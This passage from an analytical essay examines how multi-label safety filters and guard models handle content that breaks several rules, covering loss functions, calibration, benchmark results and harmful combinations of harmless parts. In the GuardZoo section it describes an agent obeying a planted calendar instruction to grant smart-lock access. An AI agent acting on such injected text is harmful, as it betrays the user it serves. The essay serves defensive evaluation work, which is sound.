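Binary relevance would predict 111, which always gets exactly one label wrong. Label powerset or a chain would predict one of the real combinations, which is completely right a third of the time and otherwise gets two labels wrong. Dembczyński and colleagues prove that the same prediction minimises both Hamming loss and exact-match loss if the labels are independent given the text, or if one combination has a probability of at least 0.5. Otherwise, the best prediction for one loss can do very badly on the other. With thirteen labels, the best prediction for exact match can have a Hamming loss almost 0.73 above the minimum.

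This disagreement doesn't matter for a filter that only has to block or allow the message. Both predictions include a violation, and the message certainly contains one, so blocking is right either way.

In a second, more worrying example, the probability of no violation is 0.4, of A alone 0.3 and of B alone 0.3. The probability of a violation is therefore 0.6, but minimising Hamming loss gives "none" because each category has a probability of only 0.3. Minimising exact-match loss also gives "none" because that is the most probable combination. A chain also gives "none" because it rejects A at 0.3, then rejects B at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

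Exact match goes wrong here because it treats confusing A with B as just as bad as calling a violation safe. Hamming loss goes wrong because it averages over separate questions and never asks whether anything is wrong with the message. A blocking decision needs a loss that ignores which rule the message breaks and counts only two errors, letting a violation through and blocking a permitted message. The filter should block when

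P(at least one violation) > cost of a wrongful block / (cost of a wrongful block + cost of a miss)

If a wrongful block and a miss are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.5 and the filter should block the message. If a wrongful block is twice as bad as a miss, the cutoff is 0.67 and the filter should let the message through.

Estimating the probability of at least one violation requires much less than a full model of all 8,192 combinations. It is 1 minus the probability of no violations, and a separate safe-or-unsafe output can estimate it directly. A classifier chain can also compute the probability of no violations with little computation, by multiplying the probability that the first category is absent by the probability that the second is absent given that the first is, and so on. In the example, this is 0.7 × 0.57 = 0.4, so the probability of at least one violation is 0.6. Choosing the chain's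 labels one step at a time loses this information.

### When combined harm costs more

The type of violation matters again if some combinations are worse than the sum of their parts. A threat with the target's address in it may be much more dangerous than a threat and an address in separate messages. Suppose that a wrongful block costs 1, missing a single violation costs 1, and missing both together costs 5. The filter gives a message a 0.2 probability of each violation. What it should do depends on how likely they are to occur together:

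| | Both present with probability 0.04 | Both present with probability 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of no violation | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Probability of exactly one | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Expected cost of letting it through | 0.32 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.52 | 0.10 + 5 × 0.15 = 0.85 |
| Expected cost of blocking it | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Cheaper choice | Let it through | Block it |

The message in the right-hand column is less likely to break at least one rule, but it's the one the filter should block. The category scores are the same in both columns, so no rule that uses only those scores can get both messages right. A safe-or-unsafe output isn't enough either, because it doesn't separate single violations from combined ones. The developer needs an estimate of how likely a message is to violate both categories at once, at least for the few pairs of categories that are especially harmful together.

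That estimate has to be for the particular message. Dembczyński and colleagues distinguish conditional dependence, which remains once the item's content is taken into account, from marginal dependence, which is how labels co-occur across a whole dataset. Threats and addresses might often appear together in a platform's traffic and still be independent given the text of a message, since the text may be enough to determine each label separately. Counting how often two labels co-occur in training data measures only marginal dependence.

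Marginal dependence can still help a filter learn from limited data. Dembczyński and colleagues tested this on artificial datasets of 50 training items using stacking, in which a second round of classifiers corrects each label using the predictions for the others. Stacking beat binary relevance when the labels followed similar patterns, even though they were conditionally independent, but did slightly worse when the labels were unrelated. This may explain why, as *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022) points out, dozens of studies found benefits from modelling labels together on measures that in theory don't require it. Similar gains are plausible for rare policy categories.

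### Adding category outputs to a safe-or-unsafe output

A filter can produce both a safe-or-unsafe output and category outputs, and block if either indicates harm. Zaratiana and colleagues tested this with GLiGuard, a 0.3-billion-parameter model that produces all these outputs in one pass. It uses a softmax to choose between safe and unsafe, and separate sigmoids for fourteen harm categories and a "benign" label. Each of these labels has a threshold of 0.5, and if none reaches it, the model picks the label with the highest score. If two harm categories score 0.4 and "benign" scores 0.3, the filter therefore blocks, but if "benign" scores 0.45, the decision depends on the safe-or-unsafe output.

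On five sets of prompts, the researchers compared the safe-or-unsafe output alone with the combined rule. The F1 scores below are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Safe-or-unsafe output only | With harm categories | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 73.0 | 69.0 | −4.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 85.7 | 85.2 | −0.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 93.4 | 97.7 | +4.3 |
| HarmBench | 95.8 | 99.0 | +3.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.4 | 87.5 | +0.1 |
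| Average | 87.0 | 87.7 | +0.7 |

The combined rule can only add blocks, so it catches at least as many violations and makes at least as many false alarms. It helped most on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, where a high share of the prompts are clearly harmful or adversarial, so blocking more adds few false alarms. The OpenAI set has more borderline prompts, and the extra false alarms there outweighed the extra catches. On chatbot replies, the average F1 didn't change, because small losses on three benchmarks offset a gain of 2.1 on HarmBench. Zaratiana and colleagues also tried adding an output that detects jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules). With all three outputs, the average for prompts was 87.3, lower than with harm categories alone.

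The average gain of 0.7 is small, and the researchers chose this rule because it scored best on the same benchmarks. The larger changes on individual benchmarks are more convincing evidence that the category outputs catch some prompts that the safe-or-unsafe output misses. The ablation doesn't show whether those prompts contain several violations. GLiGuard may also be poorly prepared for prompts with several violations, because the researchers got its category labels by asking GPT-4.1 to assign one harm category to each unsafe item.

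### Whether the scores are real probabilities

The arithmetic in this section assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 40% of the messages it scores at 0.4 are violations. Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If a guard model is 95% confident about 1,000 messages and right about 800 of them, the gap for that bin is 15 percentage points.

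Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. They converted each model's raw scores for its verdict words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", into probabilities. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for replies, at 11.4%. Most models were overconfident, and on one benchmark several gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had a calibration error of 34.9% despite a high F1 score of 0.928.

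Some of those models are now old, but newer ones have similar problems. Lek and colleagues compared thirteen guard models and found average calibration errors from 8.75% to 25.77%. In the table below, the ranking score summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, while F1 uses a fixed threshold of 0.5.

| Model | Ranking score | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.828 | 13.8% |
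| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.848 | 10.9% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.849 | 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.781 | 9.5% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.814 | 0.701 | 25.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.773 | 0.353 | 19.8% |

Qwen3Guard is the best of these at ranking unsafe content above safe content, but its probabilities are less reliable than those of some weaker rankers. ShieldGemma 2B had a ranking score of 0.91 on SafeRLHF, a set of chatbot replies, but an F1 of only 0.26, presumably because most of the unsafe replies scored below the 0.5 threshold. A lower threshold would have caught many more of them. When a filter's scores are this low, two violations in the same message may both stay under the threshold even if the model scores them higher than safe content.

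LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built, had the lowest error. It estimates how likely the text would be if it were unsafe and how likely if it were safe, then converts the ratio into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, which is seldom true in real traffic. A message that is nine times as likely under "unsafe" as under "safe" gets a score of 0.9, but if only 1% of messages are violations, the actual probability that it is a violation is about 8%. Any guard model's calibration can shift like this between a benchmark and real use, so developers need to check it on their own traffic.

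Scores from guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict can be even harder to combine. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares one such model with a guard that gives only a score. The reasoning model put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, which leaves almost no weak signals to combine and no useful range in which to move a threshold. When false positives were limited to 1%, it kept about a tenth of its recall. The score-only guard had a calibration error of 4.3%, and when it handed off the half of cases it was least confident about, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. A developer could similarly send messages with several middling scores to a human reviewer.

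Calibration is sometimes easy to improve. Temperature scaling makes an overconfident model's scores less extreme by dividing its raw scores by a constant, chosen using labelled examples. It reduced the error of Na's score-only guard to 1.5%. It can't change a yes-or-no decision at a threshold of 0.5, because it never moves a score across 0.5, but it can change the result when a developer combines several scores or uses another threshold. It helped less in Liu and colleagues' tests, where WildGuard's average error on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, perhaps because they chose the constant on one benchmark and applied it to the others. They also tried correcting for a model's bias by measuring its response to a blank input, which helped most models on prompts but raised WildGuard's error to 24.1%. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training for semantic robustness cut the error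 of Llama Guard models by 35–40%, although Llama Guard 3 8B's error was still about 23% on one benchmark.

All of these studies measured safe-or-unsafe scores. Liu and colleagues left categories out because each model has a different list, so the results don't show whether a harassment score of 0.4 can be trusted, or whether scores are reliable for messages that fall under more than one category. A filter can be well calibrated on average and still be unreliable on those messages. Suppose a filter gives 1,000 messages a score of 0.3 and 300 of them are violations, which is perfect calibration. In this set, 900 messages touch on one category, and 225 of those (25%) are violations. The other 100 touch on two categories, and 75 of those are violations. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would let all 75 through. Only a check within subgroups, as multicalibration requires, would reveal that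 the 100 two-category messages should have scored 0.75.

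## What tests on multi-category content show

Incomplete labels, shared blind spots and badly combined scores could each make a filter miss messages that break two rules. To check this, testers need to run the filter on many such messages, with every violation labelled, and count how many it misses. Some benchmarks now include these messages, but their published scores mostly measure how often filters assign wrong labels rather than how often they let messages through.

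### How often violations overlap

Mo and colleagues built GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations from nine earlier datasets. Some are ordinary chats and others are records of AI agents using software tools. Three language models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) independently labelled each conversation using fifteen categories. The researchers accepted a label when all three models agreed on whether the conversation was safe and exactly which categories it violated. The models agreed on 20,133 conversations, and human annotators labelled the other 12,327.

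Of the 16,423 unsafe conversations, 5,776 (35.17%) violate more than one category. This share depends on the list of categories. The researchers merged some categories that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, so content that would have violated both counts as a single violation.

In one example, a user asks an agent for the details of a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a planted instruction to give Amy permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the agent obeys. The example is labeled agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent unethical behavior, but all three labels describe the same act. A message that contains a threat and a home address is different, because a filter could notice one and miss the other. The count of 5,776 doesn't separate these two kinds of case, and a filter might handle one kind much better than the other.

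### What the GuardZoo scores reveal about misses

Mo and colleagues tested guard models before and after fine-tuning them on GuardZoo. The category scores below are macro F1, out of 100.

| Model | Accuracy on safe or unsafe | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, as released | 77.0% | 21.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, fine-tuned | 89.2% | 69.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, as released | 70.0% | 3.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, fine-tuned | 88.2% | 68.8 |
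| ShieldGemma 2B, as released | 68.1% | 39.9 |
| ShieldGemma 2B, fine-tuned | 88.1% | 69.4 |

As released, Qwen3Guard 4B usually gave the right verdict but seldom the right categories. Much of this gap probably comes from mismatched taxonomies. Llama Guard 3, for example, has separate categories for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, while GuardZoo has one category for physical harm, weapons and drugs. A guard model can therefore recognise a dangerous request but get a low category score because it was trained on a different set of categories. Fine-tuning more than tripled Qwen3Guard's category score but raised its accuracy by only 12 percentage points, which fits this explanation, although the model may also have learned to recognise new kinds of harm.

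A filter can block every unsafe conversation and still lose points on its category score, so a score of 70 doesn't mean that it lets 30% of violations through. Mo and colleagues calculate category scores only on unsafe conversations. Suppose that 65% of these have one violation and 35% have two. A filter that blocks them all, but names one correct category and no others each time, finds 1 label out of an average of 1.35. Its micro F1 is 2 / (2 + 0.35), or about 0.85.

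The paper doesn't report recall, either overall or by the number of violated categories, but its other figures give a rough lower bound on overall recall. The fine-tuned Qwen3Guard 4B detected unsafe content with 89.2% accuracy and an F1 of 91.4%. In 1,000 test conversations, those scores imply 108 errors and about 574 unsafe conversations correctly flagged. The researchers kept two of the nine datasets for a separate test, and at most 16,423 of the remaining 25,797 conversations are unsafe, or 637 per 1,000. If the test conversations are typical of these, the model missed at most 63 of 637 unsafe conversations, or about 10%.

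The published results are compatible with overlaps being much easier to catch than single violations, or much harder. If 35% of the unsafe test conversations have several violations, then at one extreme the model misses none of these and 15% of the conversations with a single violation. At the other extreme, it misses 28% of the conversations with several violations and none of those with one.

### The missing comparison

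The simplest useful addition would be a table of miss rates for conversations with one, two, and three or more violations. This wouldn't be enough by itself, as these invented counts show:

| Message violates | Messages | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment only | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Privacy only | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Both | 200 | 30 | 15% |

The filter misses 15% of messages that combine harassment with a privacy violation, but only 10% of messages that are just harassment. This excess miss rate of 5 percentage points means that harassment was harder to catch when a privacy violation came with it. Overlaps appear easier if the 15% is instead compared with the miss rate for all messages with one violation, which is 20% (160 of 800). Testing whether filters do worse at intersections therefore requires separate results for each pair of categories, based on comparable messages.

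GuardZoo has the labels for such a table, but some cells would contain very few conversations. Fifteen categories form 105 pairs, and only 70 conversations in the benchmark violate the child abuse category alone. The main test set holds a fifth of the available conversations, so it probably has at most about 14 of these, and each miss would change the miss rate by at least 7 percentage points.

Tables like this are hard to find for text filters, whether they would show that overlaps are harder to catch or easier.

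### Finding some of the violations in a post

In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify several violations in the same text. Their test has 1,400 texts and twelve violation labels. Of the 980 texts that break a rule, 793 (81%) have at least two labels. They tested more than 20 general-purpose language models, most of them from 2025, and measured coverage, which is the share of a text's true labels that the model finds, averaged over the unsafe texts. A model that finds one of two violations scores 50% on that text.

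Coverage also sets an upper limit on the miss rate. A model with 86% coverage can have missed every correct label in at most 14% of the unsafe texts, because each of those texts contributes zero to the average.

| Model | Coverage | Highest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 86% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 82% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81% | 19% |
| Qwen3 30B | 80% | 20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 22% |
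| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 25% |

The lowest possible miss rate is zero for all of them. A model that found exactly one correct label in every unsafe text would have only 57% coverage, but a filter that applied the union rule to its labels would still block every unsafe text.

Dong and colleagues conclude that models flag common violations but overlook rarer ones that accompany them. Their evidence is the gap between micro F1 and macro F1, which weights every category equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.79 on micro F1 and 0.54 on macro F1. The benchmark has 575 texts labelled as insults and only 34 labelled as drug abuse, so this gap is good evidence that models do worse on rare categories. But it doesn't show that models miss rare violations because another violation is present. Testing that would require comparing how well models detect drug abuse when it appears alone and when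 it appears with an insult.

The benchmark's design also affects what "co-occurring" means. Seven of the twelve labels name an aspect of the target, such as gender, religion or disability, so a single insult about someone's nationality can get two labels even though it may be closer to one category of harm aimed at a particular group than to two separate harms. Three language models proposed the labels, and people settled the cases where all three disagreed. DeepSeek-v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were two of these models, so their scores may be slightly inflated.

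Some of the texts are also artificial, because Dong and colleagues used Grok-3 to merge short fragments on related topics into longer texts with several violations. A merged text may be easier or harder to judge than one a person wrote. But merging could help measure the excess miss rate, since a tester who kept the original fragments could run a filter on each fragment and then on the merged text.

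More reasoning didn't help models find the extra violations. With "thinking mode" on, DeepSeek-v3.1's coverage fell from 86% to 63%, and GLM-4.5's fell from 85% to 79%. Dong and colleagues suggest that open-ended reasoning led the models away from the literal rules. Adding two worked examples to the prompt barely changed average F1 across six models.

### When another category catches the violation

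Some evidence suggests that one category's score can catch items that another's misses. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, describe a classifier with fourteen category scores. They set a cutoff at which it flagged at most 5% of safe items, then counted how many unsafe items it caught under two rules. The union rule counted an item as caught if any of the fourteen scores flagged it, while the stricter rule required a flag from the score for the item's labelled category.

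| Harmful requests | Caught by any category | Caught by the labelled category |
|---|---|---|
| All categories (1,479) | 78.6% | 75.3% |
| Sexual content (96) | 86.5% | 74.0% |
| Illegal activities (110) | 76.4% | 66.4% |
| Hate and harassment (113) | 85.0% | 83.2% |
| Privacy (112) | 86.6% | 86.6% |

Scores for other categories caught 48 requests that the labelled category's score missed, and another 17 among 1,040 harmful replies. The biggest gains were for sexual content and illegal activities. Ovalle and colleagues attribute these gains to overlap with neighbouring categories such as sex crimes and fraud. For privacy, the other thirteen scores caught no additional cases.

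This is the hoped-for result under the union rule, but the rule could not have reduced the number of requests caught, because checking additional scores against the same cutoff can only add to it. Each test item also has just one label. Some of the extra requests caught may break two rules, while others may break one and resemble a violation of another, so the results can't show whether the classifier catches a larger share of true overlaps than of single violations.

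Ovalle and colleagues also tried to avoid teaching their classifier that categories don't overlap. They left most of the missing labels on harmful items out of the training calculation instead of counting each one as a "no". Each harmful item got at most one explicit "no", for a category unrelated to its known violations. An item labelled as fraud, for example, would never get a "no" for illegal activity, because the two often occur together. Their main results compare the finished classifier with other companies' models, so they don't isolate the effect of this choice.

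### Getting every policy right at once

Some low scores come from asking a model to apply many policies at once. OpenAI gave gpt-oss-safeguard several policies together and counted an answer as correct only if the model classified the text correctly under all of them. The table compares this exact-match score with F1 on the moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022.

| Model | Exact match over several policies | F1 on the 2022 dataset |
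|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% |

Exact match falls quickly as the number of policies grows, even if the model is just as good at each one, so the drop from 83% to 46% may not reflect a failure at intersections. If a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of ten policies, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only 0.95¹⁰ = 60% of the time. An exact match of 46.3% would correspond to 86% accuracy per policy with five policies, 93% with ten, and 96% with twenty. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so there's no way to tell which is closest. The two columns also come from different test sets.

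A model can fail this test even on text that violates one policy or none. It fails on a harmless message if it wrongly applies one policy out of ten, and on a message with two violations if it finds only one, even though a filter would still block that message. The scores do show a benefit from training a model to apply written policies. The 120b safeguard model beat the general model it came from by 14 percentage points on exact match but only 2.5 on F1.

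*AdaGuard* (2026), which presents guard models for user-defined policies, shows how many of these failures affect the decision to block. With policies of 51 to 100 rules, its 8-billion-parameter model gave the right safe-or-unsafe verdict on 88.4% of items and exactly the right set of rules on 77.2%. Since getting the rules right means getting the verdict right, the model got the rules wrong but the verdict right on 11.2% of items, and the verdict wrong on 11.6%. About half of the exact-match failures therefore made no difference to blocking.

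Long policies are still a problem. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guard models that read a policy in their prompt, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 23.6% when it judged content against the whole policy and 52.4% when it judged one rule at a time. The 20b model went from 22.5% to 44.5%. Larger frontier models gained less from judging rules separately. The smaller models seem able to apply many rules individually that they fail to apply as part of a full policy. But this difficulty comes from the number of rules the model has to check, not the number a message breaks, so a model could struggle with an 80-rule policy even on messages that break only one rule.

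### One model or several specialists

Training one model on many categories could also cause errors through task interference, where training on one task makes the model worse at another because both use the same parameters. Mo and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes emails without the user's permission, which breaks the rules for agents but might not fit the usual definition of harmful content or a cyberattack. They argue that a single model must combine very different standards, which blurs the boundaries between them.

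Their alternative, RouteGuard, divides the fifteen categories among five small specialist models, called experts. It works in three steps:

1. A router, which is itself a guard model, reads the conversation and lists the domains that might apply. The domains are agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. For a safe conversation, the list should be empty.
2. The expert for each listed domain reads the conversation and names the violated categories in its domain, or answers "none".
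3. The system combines the experts' answers and treats the conversation as unsafe if any expert found a violation.

For the conversation about the smart lock, the router should list agent safety, cybersecurity and non-violent misconduct. Any one of the three experts could then block it. But if the router returns an empty list, no expert checks the conversation. If this happens for 5% of overlapping messages, the system misses at least 5% of them, however accurate the experts are.

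RouteGuard with an 8-billion-parameter router had a macro category F1 of 70.99, compared with 70.54 for Qwen3Guard 8B, the best single fine-tuned model. Its accuracy at classifying conversations as safe or unsafe was 89.19%, compared with 88.99%, a difference of about 10 conversations in a test set of roughly 5,160. Differences this small are weak evidence about interference.

The specialists do make a bigger difference in particular domains. The table gives macro F1 within each domain, for models of two sizes.

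| Domain | Specialist, 0.6B | Single model, 0.6B | Specialist, 8B | Single model, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.4 | 80.6 | 93.6 | 83.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.7 | 80.6 | 83.7 | 81.4 |
| Physical harm | 78.6 | 73.1 | 80.3 | 78.3 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5 | 82.6 | 83.3 | 82.8 |
| Social risks | 70.7 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 74.2 |

The specialist's advantage in agent safety is large at both sizes. That domain has only one category, and many of its examples probably come from datasets made specifically for agents, so the specialist's task is narrow and its examples are distinctive. The larger single model did better than the specialist on social risks, perhaps because training on the other domains helped with a mixture that includes hate speech, politics, misinformation and sexual content. Interference seems to affect some domains but not all.

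RouteGuard's smallest version shows that category scores can be a poor guide to blocking. With a 0.6-billion-parameter router, it was better than a single model of that size at naming the type of violation (macro F1 rose from 62.7 to 67.8) but slightly worse at deciding whether content was safe or unsafe (accuracy fell from 87.4% to 86.3%).

Mo and colleagues also tested whether specialisation caused the gains by using five experts that had each trained on every category. With a small router, a version that used two of these generalists slightly beat RouteGuard on macro F1, but with a 4-billion-parameter router, the specialists did best. The benefit of specialists therefore seems to depend on a router good enough to choose between them.

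On the two datasets that none of the models had trained on, every system did much worse at naming categories. RouteGuard 8B's advantage over its strongest rival, a fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 8B, was again mostly in naming categories, where its micro F1 was 53.0 against 46.4. The two were almost tied at detecting unsafe content, with F1 scores of 66.3 and 66.1.

Signs of interference were clearer when domains were added one after another. A single model trained on each new domain in turn lost some of its ability to identify the categories. RouteGuard kept more of that ability because it added each domain by training a new expert and updating the router with a 20% sample of the data, without changing the old experts.

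This kind of interference doesn't necessarily produce a positive excess miss rate, which compares overlaps with single violations in the same model. If training on agent safety makes a model worse at detecting hate speech, the model will also miss more messages that contain only hate speech. The interference produces a positive excess miss rate only if it worsens detection more for overlaps than for single violations.

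### Conflicting directions in image generators

The clearest measurements of harm categories interfering with each other come from image generation. In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied safety guidance, which changes how a model generates an image instead of checking the finished image.

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step. At every step, it predicts the noise with the user's prompt and again without it. The difference between the two predictions gives a direction towards an image that fits the prompt. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), an earlier safety method, also makes a prediction from a list of harmful keywords:

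harmful direction = noise predicted with the harmful keywords − noise predicted with no text

To prevent several kinds of harm, developers usually put the keywords for all of them into one list. The safety method derives a single direction from that list and steers the image away from that direction.

Xiang and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 sexual prompts and 500 violent ones. The table shows the share of prompts that produced images that automatic detectors flagged as harmful.

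| Keywords used for guidance | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

On sexual prompts, guidance with only the keywords for sexual content almost eliminated harmful images. Adding the keywords for the other six categories undid most of this reduction and raised the harmful share to 48.8%. On violent prompts, using all the keywords was also worse than using only those for violence, but the difference was much smaller.

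The same pattern appeared with other models and methods. On Stable Diffusion 3, the harmful share for sexual prompts was 7.8% with matching keywords and 18.2% with all keywords. With SAFREE, a method that removes harmful meaning from the prompt's numerical representation, the shares were 32.6% and 63.0%. I am less sure that the wrong keywords increase the harmful share. Hate keywords raised it on sexual prompts from 67.2% to 72.4% in the main test, but made almost no difference with a more detailed keyword list (67.4%) or on Stable Diffusion 3 (50.2%, against 51.0% with no guidance).

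Directions can partly cancel when they are averaged. Each direction can be drawn as an arrow of length 1 on a flat surface. If the arrow for sexual content is (1, 0) and the arrow for hate is (−0.6, 0.8), which points partly the opposite way, their average is (0.2, 0.4). The push along the sexual-content direction drops from 1 to 0.2, so steering away from the average does little to prevent sexual images. Even unrelated directions weaken each other when averaged. If the hate arrow were (0, 1), the push would drop to 0.5, and with seven unrelated directions it would drop to about 0.14.

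With SLD, the model makes one prediction from the whole keyword list rather than averaging the categories' directions. But when Xiang and colleagues compared the combined direction with each category's own, the match for sexual content was notably weak on sexual prompts. They also found that the relationships between directions changed from step to step. Combining categories can help, though, as it did on violent prompts, where hate and sexual keywords together worked better than either did alone.

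Their remedy is to steer away from only one category at a time. At each step, the method compares every category's harmful direction with the direction of the user's prompt, using the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (harmful direction · prompt direction) / (length of harmful direction × length of prompt direction)

The category with the highest cosine is the one the image is heading towards most directly, so the method steers away from only that category until the next step. On a set of 3,443 prompts, this reduced the share of harmful images from 25.2% with ordinary SLD to 9.8%. On three other sets, the share fell from 12.7% to 10.2%, from 15.7% to 9.8%, and from 7.1% to 3.9%. Image quality on harmless prompts hardly changed, but the time per image rose from 4.0 to 10.3 seconds because the model needs a separate prediction for each category.

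Having GPT-4o choose one category from the prompt before generation began was less reliable. It reduced the share of harmful images from 25.2% to 12.3% on the set of 3,443 prompts but raised it from 15.7% to 20.1% on another set. Xiang and colleagues suggest that language models misclassify mixed or ambiguous prompts, and that a fixed choice can't adapt as the image develops.

The size of the improvement also depends on the keywords. When the researchers replaced SLD's keywords with synonyms, its harmful share on the set of 3,443 prompts fell from 25.2% to 14.8% without the new method. Adding the method reduced it only to 10.6%. In the experiment that revealed the conflict, the researchers grouped the prompts as either sexual or violent and varied how many categories the safeguard targeted. They did not measure what happens when a prompt itself combines two harms. Steering away from one category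 at a time might leave one of those harms unaddressed.

These results don't carry over directly to text filters. A generator can move the image in only one direction at each step, so the categories have to share that direction. A filter can score the same message separately for each of thirteen categories, and under the union rule with fixed thresholds, adding a category can't unblock a message that another category has flagged. Something similar to cancellation can happen in a filter only if the categories affect each other's scores, as they do when a softmax makes the scores add up to one or when training for one category changes parameters that another depends on.

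## When permitted parts form a prohibited whole

A post can be prohibited even when each of its parts is permitted, as when it combines a person's name with a photograph of their house. Making a classifier more accurate on each part doesn't help, because even a perfect one would pass both. By contrast, when a filter misses a message that breaks two rules, at least one of its category classifiers has failed to detect something it was built to detect.

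### A formal definition

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, define the problem for image generators. Let F(x) be 1 if x is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the concepts in a request, and let G be the generator that turns them into one image. The request is a harmful combination of permitted parts if

F(v₁) = … = F(vₙ) = 1 and F(G(v₁, …, vₙ)) = 0

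One of their examples is a syringe and some white powder, which together suggest drug use. The same definition applies to a filter on users' posts if G only puts the parts side by side.

Defining F as an ideal judge who always agrees with platform policy and human opinion hides much of the difficulty. An image of a syringe next to white powder could show drug use or a pharmacist at work. Another pair, a child and an arcade, is meant to suggest underage gambling, but most pictures of children in arcades do not. A list of forbidden pairs would therefore block many innocent images.

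### Why adding up scores for the parts fails

A developer might try giving each part of a post a score and blocking the post when the total reaches a threshold. This can work for a single prohibited pair. If a puppy in a bath and a bottle of bleach each score 0.5, everything else scores 0, and the threshold is 1, the filter blocks only posts that contain both.

It breaks down when prohibited pairs cross. Suppose a post shows someone about to get a snack, along with the snack. Grapes are poisonous to dogs, and peanut butter is dangerous for a child with a peanut allergy, but the other two pairings are fine:

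| | Grapes | Plain peanut butter |
|---|---|---|
| Puppy | Block | Allow |
| Child with a peanut allergy | Allow | Block |

Write s for the score of a part. To block the two dangerous pairs, the filter needs

s(puppy) + s(grapes) ≥ t
s(child) + s(peanut butter) ≥ t

Adding these two lines shows that the four scores must total at least 2t. To allow the two harmless pairs, it needs

s(puppy) + s(peanut butter) < t
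s(child) + s(grapes) < t

Adding these shows that the same four scores must total less than 2t, which is a contradiction. No choice of scores or threshold can get all four pairs right, however much data the developer has.

Weighting the parts differently doesn't help, because a weighted score is just another score. Combining the parts' probabilities as though they were independent, with 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), doesn't help either. A filter using that formula blocks a pair when (1 − p)(1 − q) is small enough, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the same proof applies.

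Under the union rule, the filter blocks a post when any one part reaches the threshold. It can block the puppy with the grapes only if the puppy or the grapes reach the threshold alone, and then it also blocks every other post with a puppy or every other post with grapes. The union rule therefore fails with just one prohibited pair, whereas adding scores fails only when there are two prohibited pairs whose parts can be swapped to make two permitted pairs.

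All of this applies to scoring the parts of a post separately, not to scoring policy categories separately. A filter can still have one classifier for violence and another for privacy, and apply the union rule to them, as long as each classifier reads the whole post. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on one of its image generators, uses an example to explain why Google has a classifier that reads images and text together. The request "image of a pig" is harmless alone, but it becomes degrading when combined with a picture of a person from a marginalized group.

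### Tests with sets of harmless images

A model that reads the parts together can detect the combination, but it can still miss it. Lv and colleagues tested this with 287 harmful and 287 harmless sets of images, none containing text. For most of the harmful sets, a language model wrote a harmful scene and split it into visual clues, one per image, each meant to be harmless alone, and image generators drew them. In one set, a railway, an approaching train and a solitary figure together suggest a suicide.

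Commercial moderation services usually take one image at a time, so the researchers merged each set into a single image for them. They tested the general models with both merged and separate images. The table also includes MiShield, a model they trained for this task.

| Model | Harmful sets caught, merged | Harmless sets not passed, merged | Harmful sets caught, separate | Harmless sets not passed, separate |
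|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | 16.4% | 3.5% | – | – |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 9.4% | 1.4% | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.5% | 10.1% | 75.6% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.4% | 9.8% | 86.1% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.1% | 9.1% | 94.1% | 32.8% |
| MiShield 8B | 70.0% | 3.1% | 92.0% | 9.8% |

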